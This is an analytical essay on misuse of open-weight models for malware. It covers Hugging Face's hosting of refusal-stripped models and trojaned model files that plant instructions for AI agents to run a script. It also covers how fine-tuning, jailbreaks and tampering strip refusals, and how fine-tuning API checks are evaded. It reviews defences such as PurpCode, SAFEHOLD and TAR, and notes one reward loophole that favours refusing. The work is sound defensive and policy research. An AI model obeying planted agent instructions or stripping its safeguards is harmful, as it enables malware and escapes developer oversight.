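Hubs, the platforms that host model files, can act where the licensor can't or won't. The content policy of Hugging Face, the best-known hub, applies whatever licence the uploader chose. According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, it forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists penalties including removing or disabling the content and suspending the account.

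The word "designed" excludes general-purpose models, but it also makes enforcement depend on what an uploader appears to have intended, and people can avoid trouble by describing their model more carefully. Hugging Face has a stricter rule for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, which requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that their content "could be used" to generate it. Applied to malware, that standard would cover nearly every capable coding model.

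Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This count of tags probably includes several copies of the same model in different file formats, and many models too weak to be much use to an attacker. It excludes models whose uploaders didn't tag the removal.

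In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same creator stayed up, including another stripped GLM-5.3 without the offensive label, which users can download after accepting conditions. Stokel-Walker also found a model from a different uploader that was advertised as having produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests. It is hard to see how that complies with a ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one model and left others.

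Hugging Face has milder options than removal. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes making a flagged model less visible in feeds, asking its owner to restrict downloads or make it private, and disabling access. Staff first disabled the browser demo features for GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board, then decided to block access to it completely. Anyone can report a model, but the company's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent, though it also lets the uploader and everyone else read a security researcher's complaint.

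People who defend hosting these models mainly argue that security defenders need models that answer questions about attacks, and that removing refusals doesn't prove criminal intent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody appears to have measured the share. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, is critical of the hub but accepts that professionals investigating vulnerabilities find such models useful.

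Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, which is a good argument for hosting open-weight models. But staff reportedly used the original model, not a stripped version, so the episode doesn't show that defenders need the 6,500 stripped models.

Woodward's objection is about scale. A determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but a hub offers models with the safeguards already removed to people who couldn't or wouldn't do it themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, since nobody controls a model after its release. WYSU (2026) reports that members of the US House attended a demonstration of stripped models in April, after which Representative Andy Ogles called their ready availability frightening.

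Some of the downloads are also dangerous to the user. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Malspark found five Hugging Face repositories containing harmful model files. Two files held a Windows trojan, and the other three carried instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Their titles advertised uncensored models or models with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but this did not remove copies that people had already downloaded. An identical copy of one file was also still available from Ollama, another distributor, whose page showed 173 downloads.

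The malicious files were an easy case for moderators, because a scanner can find a trojan and nobody has a legitimate reason to hide one in a model. GitHub has dealt with harder cases for years. Under its policy, it permits dual-use exploit research, assumes good intentions, and restricts a particular item only in rare cases of "very widespread abuse". That works fairly well for published exploits, which often lose value as people install the fix. A stripped model doesn't lose value in the same way, which is a reason for a model hub to act earlier.

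The case for removal is strongest for models advertised as able to produce malware. Removing them would barely affect researchers, who can use other models, and might stop some novices. A ban on every model tagged as uncensored would be harder to justify. It would include many models with no particular link to hacking, and uploaders could avoid it by changing the tag. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, wants a middle course that lets people customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

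### What the EU AI Act asks of modifiers

European law places some duties on developers regardless of the licence. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model usually becomes a provider too if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification.

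Cursor would pass that threshold. Its employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's training. By that estimate, Cursor used three times as much computing power as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it should count as the model's provider.

The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its total training exceeds 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Robinson estimates that Composer 2 would exceed this threshold if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

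The test works badly for misuse because removing a model's refusals, like typical fine-tuning, takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. Someone who removes a large model's refusals and uploads the result will therefore usually have no obligations as a provider, while a company that uses a lot of computing power to make a model better at ordinary programming will have them.

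Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training-data summary. To qualify, a developer has to release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption if it sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Llama 4's 700-million-user clause and Kimi K3's rule for hosting businesses both appear to disqualify them. The guidelines allow narrow, proportionate terms that protect safety, so a developer could ban malware and still qualify. Cursor can't claim the exemption for Composer 2 because it doesn't release the weights.

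### Whether a licence stops anyone

A licence can prevent misuse only if the user knows the rule and cares about it, or if somebody notices the breach and can respond.

Few individual users are likely to read the terms. Meta's agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or uses or distributes any part of the model, so a person who got a copy from a friend is supposedly bound by a document they have never seen. Companies are more attentive to the terms, but they are also the users least likely to write ransomware. A bank's legal department will probably read the licence before letting programmers install a model, and a hosting business could lose the right to offer a popular model if it ignored the terms.

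Licensors have almost no way to detect a breach on someone else's computer. BigCode reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model", but it cannot do so when the weights run offline. Meta can terminate the agreement and demand that the user delete the model, but it would have to trust the user to comply. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged before releasing GLM-5.3 that it would be unable to control how people modified the model. A licensor is more likely to learn of misuse from a hosting company's logs or a police investigation, usually after the attack has happened.

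A licensor would find it difficult to sue even with good evidence. Meta's agreement sends disputes to the courts of California, which is little help against an anonymous defendant abroad. Copyright may not protect model weights, because an automated process produces them, and courts have yet to settle the question. If it doesn't, the licensor has to rely on contract, and someone who received the weights from a third party could argue that they never agreed to the licence. Criminal prosecution of a ransomware gang doesn't depend on a licence clause.

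No licensor is publicly known to have sued someone or terminated a licence because they used an open-weight model to write harmful code, though some disputes may have ended privately. The October takedown is the closest to enforcement, but it can't have relied on a malware clause in the base model's licence, because GLM-5.3's near-MIT terms don't contain one.

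## Whether trained refusals survive fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can lose its base model's refusals even if it keeps the same licence. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce refusals. The usual training score measures only how closely the model reproduces the new example answers, so it doesn't get worse if the model also becomes more likely to write malware.

How much anyone can do to prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals depends on who runs the training and why. A company that trains a model on its own harmless code may weaken the refusals by accident. A security firm has to train on descriptions of attacks because its analysts need a model that understands them. Someone planning misuse may upload harmful examples to a provider's fine-tuning service. With such a service, the provider runs the training and hosts the model, so the customer never holds the weights, and the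 provider can inspect the data, change the training or refuse to release the result.

### Refusals lost by accident

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's public service, for less than 20 cents. The altered model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware, according to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The researchers also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so users can weaken them without intending to.

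The size of the accidental damage is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model), made from two base models and two datasets. Measured safety differed even between models whose training was identical except for the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. It also changed with the content of the dataset and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Many of these effects were substantial.

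A company that tests only one fine-tuned copy may therefore get a result that its next training run doesn't repeat. Before-and-after refusal rates would make a model card more useful, but if the maker of a derivative reports a five-point drop from a single run, a reader can't tell whether the data or the random seed caused it.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their malware prompts. Whether it strengthens or weakens them depends largely on the example answers, so a security firm whose examples explain how attacks work may weaken its model's refusals.

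### Training on descriptions of attacks

*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) measured how fine-tuning on security data affects four small open-weight models. The training set has 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers. It is "pseudo-malicious", meaning it describes attacks in steps and in pseudo-code (an outline of a program) but contains no working harmful code. Malware accounts for 35% of the set, and phishing and other deception for 25%.

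They tested the models before and after training with garak, NVIDIA's open-source tool for attacking language models. The 14,395 test cases cover seven categories of weakness, and each score is an average of five runs. Every model did worse in every category, by 40 to 64 percentage points. Mistral 7B's failure rate on prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides the model's intended behaviour, rose from 9.1% to 68.7%.

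Most of these categories have little to do with writing malware. The closest is labelled "data and model poisoning", although its tests don't involve poisoning. They include requests for malware that evades detection or carries a harmful payload, as well as checks for toxic and threatening language. The table gives the failure rates for that category.

| Model | Original model | After the security data | After the reworded data |
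|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 14.0% | 75.0% | 11.0% |

The last column shows the proposed remedy. ElZemity and colleagues had a language model rewrite every pair, keeping the technical content but adding a warning about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B either refused to process the material or were impractical at that scale, so the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, partly because it has fewer safeguards.

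Models trained on the reworded data had lower failure rates than the originals in six of the seven categories. In the seventh, misinformation, all four models did slightly worse than before any training (20.8% against 16.0% for Mistral 7B).

This is encouraging because the two training sets cover the same attacks but had opposite effects, which suggests that how the answers are written matters more than their subject. But ElZemity and colleagues had no comparison group trained on the same amount of unrelated text, so they can't separate the effect of the attack descriptions from that of fine-tuning in general. They say the rewording preserves technical usefulness, but they report failure rates and running times, with no score for security skill. A model trained this way might also add a warning and then describe the attack anyway, which wouldn't help the victim.

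### Adding safety reasoning to a coding model

Rewording the data teaches caution by example. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct method, training a coding model to work through written safety rules before it answers. Their team at the University of Illinois won the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams attacked one another's coding models.

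The training has two stages. In the first, called rule learning, the researchers show a model a request along with rules on how to judge what the user wants, what content to allow, and which coding weaknesses the request might lead to. They collect eight answers to each request, check them automatically, and fine-tune the model on one that passes. Every answer begins with a short safety analysis. For example, if the request is to load a configuration file, the model should identify that one common function can be unsafe with untrusted input and use the safer version.

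The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks. A code analyser scans for vulnerabilities, a language model judges whether the answer helps an attacker, and test programs check that ordinary code works. Another check penalises needless refusals of basic security questions. The reward is normally 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails.

That scheme had a loophole, because an answer without code can't contain a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues mostly closed it by giving secure code the full reward of 1, a refusal 0.8, and vulnerable code 0. On such a task, refusing still earns a higher average reward than trying if the model's code would be secure less than 80% of the time, so the model has to learn from the other tasks not to refuse too often.

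Liu and colleagues followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model through both stages.

| Test | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Safe answers to the contest's attack conversations | 96.1% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Secure code on the CodeLMSec benchmark | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
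| Legitimate requests answered, though they resemble attacks | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Programming exercises solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Programming exercises solved, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

The model became much better at writing secure code, refused fewer legitimate requests, and lost little of its coding ability. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model with SafeCoder, an earlier method, it scored similarly on secure code but answered only 26.3% of the legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

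Resistance to malicious requests hardly changed. The original model already scored 99.1%, and Liu and colleagues attributed the small drop after reinforcement learning to chance. The high starting score reflects the test more than the model, because every model had a system prompt containing safety rules. Liu and colleagues had also replaced the benchmark's grader, which they considered too strict, with one that used the same rubric as their training. PurpCode is therefore better evidence that safety training can avoid obstructing legitimate users than that it makes a model much harder to misuse.

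The full-size, 32-billion-parameter version gives somewhat stronger evidence. It answered safely in 98.2% of the contest's attack conversations, compared with 91.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, even though the attackers had designed those conversations to defeat a smaller PurpCode model. For that 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues report that rule learning doubled cyber safety in one round of the contest and reinforcement learning improved it by a further factor of 1.2.

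PurpCode-32B did less well against a published multi-turn attack, resisting 87.8% of attempts compared with 95.1% for Sonnet 4, possibly because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests. The gap matters for a coding model because programmers and agents normally work over many turns. The rules are also stored in ordinary weights, so further fine-tuning could weaken them like any other trained refusals.

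### Checks on commercial fine-tuning services

Providers that fine-tune models for customers usually try to catch harmful data before training starts. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the common practice, in which a classifier reads the uploaded examples and the provider rejects the dataset if the classifier flags too many of them. Some providers also test the finished model before the customer can use it.

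OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. Microsoft's Azure service checks the data and the finished model for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers can't change the thresholds, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Microsoft says a customer who pauses a job also can't use the saved model until it passes a safety evaluation. On Amazon's Bedrock, automated tests can flag training material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*.

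None of the categories that OpenAI and Microsoft list is specifically about malicious code. OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers instructions for illegal acts, comes closest, but the company's example is shoplifting. A test for that category could include malware requests even though the guide doesn't mention them. Malware fits less easily into Microsoft's four categories.

Honest customers have trouble with the checks too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a training file for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models after accepting the same file for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer says a model failed after being retrained on data that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to keep this from happening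 again. These are two anecdotes, but they suggest that customers can't easily predict what will pass.

Researchers have defeated the moderation of commercial fine-tuning services, including for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as *Jailbreak-Tuning* reports.

### Why the topic of the data is a poor guide

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem for code and proposed a defence called SAFEHOLD. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and two Llama models on 300 harmful examples each. The fine-tuned models fulfilled 97% to 98% of 198 harmful cyber requests from HarmBench, a general collection of harmful prompts, compared with 8% to 31% for the original models. These rates include answers that engaged with a request without causing clearly severe harm, so not every fulfilled request produced a working attack.

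After the harmful training, the models could apparently still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained simple probes to classify 300 harmful and 300 harmless security requests using the models' internal activations. In the later layers, the probes scored above 0.97 on AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The scores were almost the same before and after the harmful training.

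This shows that the information needed for a refusal was still in the model but no longer led to one. It doesn't prove that the original safety mechanism survived, because Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each version of a model. A provider could perhaps use such a probe as a classifier on a model that has stopped refusing, although the researchers did not test that.

Another experiment compared harmful examples on different subjects by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 general harmful instructions and on 300 examples from each of two cybersecurity collections. The general instructions weakened refusals most on every malicious-code benchmark, with attack success reaching 98.5% on the HarmBench cyber requests, 91.6% on MalwareBench and 97.2% on RMCBench.

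A provider that screened uploads only for malware would therefore miss the data that weakened malware refusals most. If it rejected every file that describes attacks, it would turn away security firms, including any that had reworded their data as ElZemity and colleagues suggest. It would do better to look for example answers that comply with harmful requests on any subject. All three of Tian and colleagues' files contain such answers. Checking examples one by one will still miss data that is harmful only in combination, which is a reason to also test the fine-tuned model.

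The spill-over between subjects may help with those tests, because a model that has lost its refusals on all subjects should also fail on violence or hate speech. Tests in Microsoft's four categories might therefore detect it, even though none of the categories covers code. This is less certain for a model trained only on cyber examples, because Tian and colleagues measured the damage only on malicious-code requests. They also compared the three collections on only one model, and the collections may differ in style as well as subject.

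### How SAFEHOLD keeps the refusals

SAFEHOLD adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss and leaves the customer's data unchanged. Before training, the provider picks eight harmful prompts, writes one standard refusal, and records the original model's probability distribution over the first token of its reply to each prompt. The prompts stay the same whatever the customer uploads.

The first term, called decision-boundary anchoring, penalises changes in how the model starts its reply:

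L_anchor = (1/8) Σ_i Σ_v p_i(v) × [log p_i(v) − log q_i(v)]

Here q_i(v) is the probability that the original model starts its reply to prompt i with token v, and p_i(v) is the same probability for the model in training. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the outer sum over the eight prompts. The term is zero if these probabilities have not changed. Suppose the model had only two possible openings for a prompt, one refusing and one complying, and training moved the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.1. The inner sum for that prompt would be 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76.

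A fine-tuned model that is likely to start its response with a refusal can still produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues trained one model on harmful cyber data, then looked at 32 requests for which its probability of starting with a refusal was at least 0.9. The model still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

The second term, refusal-path reinforcement, therefore covers every token of the standard refusal:

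L_path = −(1/8K) Σ_i Σ_c log π_i,c

K is the number of tokens in the refusal, and π_i,c is the probability the model assigns to token c of the refusal, given prompt i and the refusal's earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum before averaging, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training can lower this term only by making the whole refusal more likely.

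The training then minimises the combined score

L = L_data + 0.6 × L_anchor + 1.0 × L_path

where L_data measures how poorly the model reproduces the customer's examples. Every training step takes all three into account, so harmful examples pull the model towards complying while the eight prompts pull it back. After training, the model runs as usual, with no extra computation for each request.

### What SAFEHOLD achieved

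Tian and colleagues tested five models on three malicious-code benchmarks after 600 training steps on entirely harmful data. They compared SAFEHOLD with five existing defences. Of the existing defences, LiSA, which alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety, reduced attack success the most. The table gives averages across the five models.

| Model version | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | HumanEval exercises solved |
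|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Harmful data with LiSA | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Harmful data with SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

SAFEHOLD cut average attack success by 72 percentage points compared with undefended training. It also left the models refusing more malicious-code requests than they had before any fine-tuning, so it must have done more than preserve old behaviour. Repeating eight refusals at each of 600 steps is a form of safety training. Both the anchoring and refusal-path terms contributed. Attack success averaged 71.9% with anchoring alone and 43.3% with the refusal path alone.

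Individual models' results varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fulfilled about 10% of the RMCBench requests after defended training, down from 97% without the defence. Mistral 7B still fulfilled between 32% and 45% of the requests on each benchmark, a poor result for a service that intends to host the model.

Oddly, models that had learned to comply with harmful requests refused 59% of harmless ones, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. Coding scores also rose above their original level, which is surprising because the training had nothing to do with ordinary programming. The original Mistral model solved only 7% of the exercises, so the scores may partly reflect how a model formats its answers.

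SAFEHOLD is also sensitive to its settings. DeepSeek-Coder's average attack success was 35% with the standard weight on the refusal path, but 70% with half that weight and 59% with double. These comparisons used a single random seed and the same benchmarks as the main results. A provider should expect a smaller benefit than reported until someone repeats the experiment on other data, because the seed alone can greatly change a fine-tuned model's measured safety.

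The over-refusal test, XSTest, covers harmless requests on general subjects, so it doesn't show how often a penetration tester would be refused. A security firm might be paying for fine-tuning to reduce refusals, which SAFEHOLD would hinder. A provider could lower the two weights for verified customers, much as it already relaxes classifiers for them.

The main limit is that the provider has to run the fine-tuning, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the two extra terms.

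### What providers have changed

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason for this, so the page doesn't support describing the closure as a response to the attacks.

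The closure will still remove one route to a model with weakened refusals, though a modest one by now. The models OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning are GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, all from April 2025. Someone who got past the checks would have an altered copy of an old model, running on OpenAI's servers under an account OpenAI can suspend. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* page, its checks cover all fine-tuned models.

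Stanford HAI argued in its brief that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones. This is fair for trained refusals, but it leaves out the screening and logging that a provider can still apply after training.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recommended it on the company's Foundry platform in February. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes that such services use an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates each job before the provider releases the model. The agent can read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model, then gives the job a risk score. Egler and colleagues tested it on eight strong attacks and found that it can detect harmful fine-tuning. Comparing the two models should help most when the training examples look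 innocent, since a change in behaviour can reveal harm that isn't visible in the data.

Some newer services give customers more control over training. VentureBeat reports that Tinker, from the start-up Thinking Machines, lets developers write their own training procedures while the company supplies the computers. Such a company could still screen the data and audit the finished model. But to use SAFEHOLD, it would have to add the two extra terms to a training procedure that its customers pay to control.

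## Safeguards in weights that anyone can download

Tinker's customers choose how to train a model, but the company's computers do the training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can control both. The argument that no safeguard can bind such a user has four premises:

1. System-level safeguards run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them.
2. The user controls the computation and can change the weights or the software around them.
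3. Tampering can weaken a model's refusals while leaving its abilities intact.
4. The developer can't recall or repair a copy that someone has already downloaded.

If all four are true, a safeguard can delay misuse by a determined user or make it harder, but can't prevent it. Casper and colleagues accept this conclusion, writing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make removing them onerous.

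The first two premises hold unless the developer keeps some control over the model. It could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, lock the model to secure hardware, or release the model in encrypted form and remain the only party able to encrypt inputs for it. Casper and colleagues discuss all three as possible stages before a full release, since none of them lets a user run the whole model independently. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, the secure hardware is highly specialised, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion.

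The second premise is weaker for people who have to use a large model through a hosting company. But even if a defence makes tampering expensive, someone has to do it only once, and everyone else can download the altered copy from a hub such as Hugging Face, which already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

The fourth premise is true, though an old copy matters less if newer models are both better and harder to misuse. The third premise is an empirical claim about how models behave, and most of the research is about this claim.

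### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals

In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested how well refusals withstand attacks without other safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused every harmful request the researchers made directly about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including cyber. The quickest, a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without modification.

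Struppek and colleagues describe the attackers as low-skilled because none of the attacks needs machine-learning expertise or complex programming. They estimate that the three attacks take about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. No novices took part, so these estimates come from people who attack models professionally. The 15-minute figure is still believable because the jailbreak was already public. The other two attacks required some development, which might well take a beginner longer.

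The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. This supports the third premise but doesn't show that the malicious code the model wrote would have worked.

The test is weaker evidence about tampering than it may appear, because the researchers used DeepSeek's official API and never changed the weights. DeepSeek could have screened for a jailbreak that was already public, or suspended accounts that used it. Any filter it had on the service didn't stop the attacks. A user with a downloaded copy faces even fewer obstacles, because they have no account to lose and DeepSeek can't fix the weakness in their copy later.

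### Ability multiplied by willingness

A model is dangerous to the extent that it both knows how to help with an attack and agrees to do so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also from FAR.AI, estimates this "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

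Accuracy is a model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful questions that a model answers. The cyber set has 516 of these questions.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the study, answered 62% of the WMDP cyber questions correctly but complied with only 5% of the harmful ones. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score of about 0.03. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples left accuracy at 62% but raised compliance to 87%, for a score of about 0.54. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.51.

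The table gives the cyber results for both model families, before and after the same kind of fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% → 35% | 3% → 60% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% → 39% | 3% → 50% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% → 44% | 1% → 80% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% → 56% | 12% → 82% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% → 62% | 5% → 87% | 0.51 |
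| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 34% → 33% | 73% → 64% | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41% → 41% | 58% → 88% | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% → 53% | 21% → 99% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 61% → 60% | 21% → 98% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% → 62% | 21% → 94% | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed in any model, as expected from the third premise. The gap generally widens with model size, mainly because larger models know more. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because it already complied with most harmful questions, and the training made it slightly less compliant.

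Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar effect. After training on 50 examples with safe answers, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 72% of the harmful cyber questions, up from 1%.

The product is a rough measure. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25, more than the smallest Llama model scored after losing its safeguards. Rescaling accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero makes the gap about 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 0.40 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger gap is then about five times the smaller, up from two and a half times in the table.

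The two scores also come from different questions. A model may do worse on the harmful questions than on the harmless ones, in which case multiplying the scores overstates the danger. Fine-tuning also damaged the answers in ways that multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure. Llama 3.1 8B's score for answer quality on ordinary trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%, while the 405-billion-parameter model's fell only from 97% to 92%.

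WMDP is also a rough measure of cyber danger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 WMDP cyber questions that found 20 testing ordinary computing knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. None of the questions requires a model to write an exploit, so the test doesn't measure how much practical help a model would give in an attack.

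### Twenty-one models under attack

In 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* announced a broader study led by the university and FAR.AI. The announcement says the team tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and managed to tamper with all of them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Five of them were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. In a smaller follow-up, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives, or easier.

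The researchers ran nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and the other seven were deliberate. An automated search tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, or 360 runs per model. A grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

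Hossain and colleagues measured how much ability a model lost in an attack and how much search effort the attack took, but didn't estimate the money or hours required. They counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. This rule excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer do much. Without it, the worst attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

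The gap between a model's worst result and its average over the deliberate attacks indicates how hard an attacker has to search for one that works. If only one attack in seven works, an attacker may have to hunt for it. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst scores of 0.86 to 0.90 and averages of 0.82 to 0.85, so almost any of the deliberate attacks would work. All 21 models had worst scores above 0.74.

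These results are strong evidence that tampering works on small models, but the harmful requests were general, and the study has no separate score for malicious code. MMLU-Pro is an imperfect guide to coding ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores on other tests, including one for coding, fell by at least as much in roughly six cases in seven.

Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory behind the study, says open-weight models are essential to AI research and accountability, and that closed models may share the same weaknesses. She doesn't treat the results as a case against open release.

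### Training a model to resist tampering

All five defended models had received extra safety training before release. Some methods of this kind are designed to make later fine-tuning harder. In one, called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack during training and measures how harmful the attacked model has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse after such an attack. The training score also penalises lost ability on ordinary tasks.

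TAR was the most durable defense in the 21-model study, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45% for the original. Some of the drop came from misformatted answers, but most came from wrong ones. Few people, whether or not they intended misuse, would want to download a model that had lost so much ability.

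CRL, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, preserved the model's general ability and gave some protection against accidental loss of safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85.

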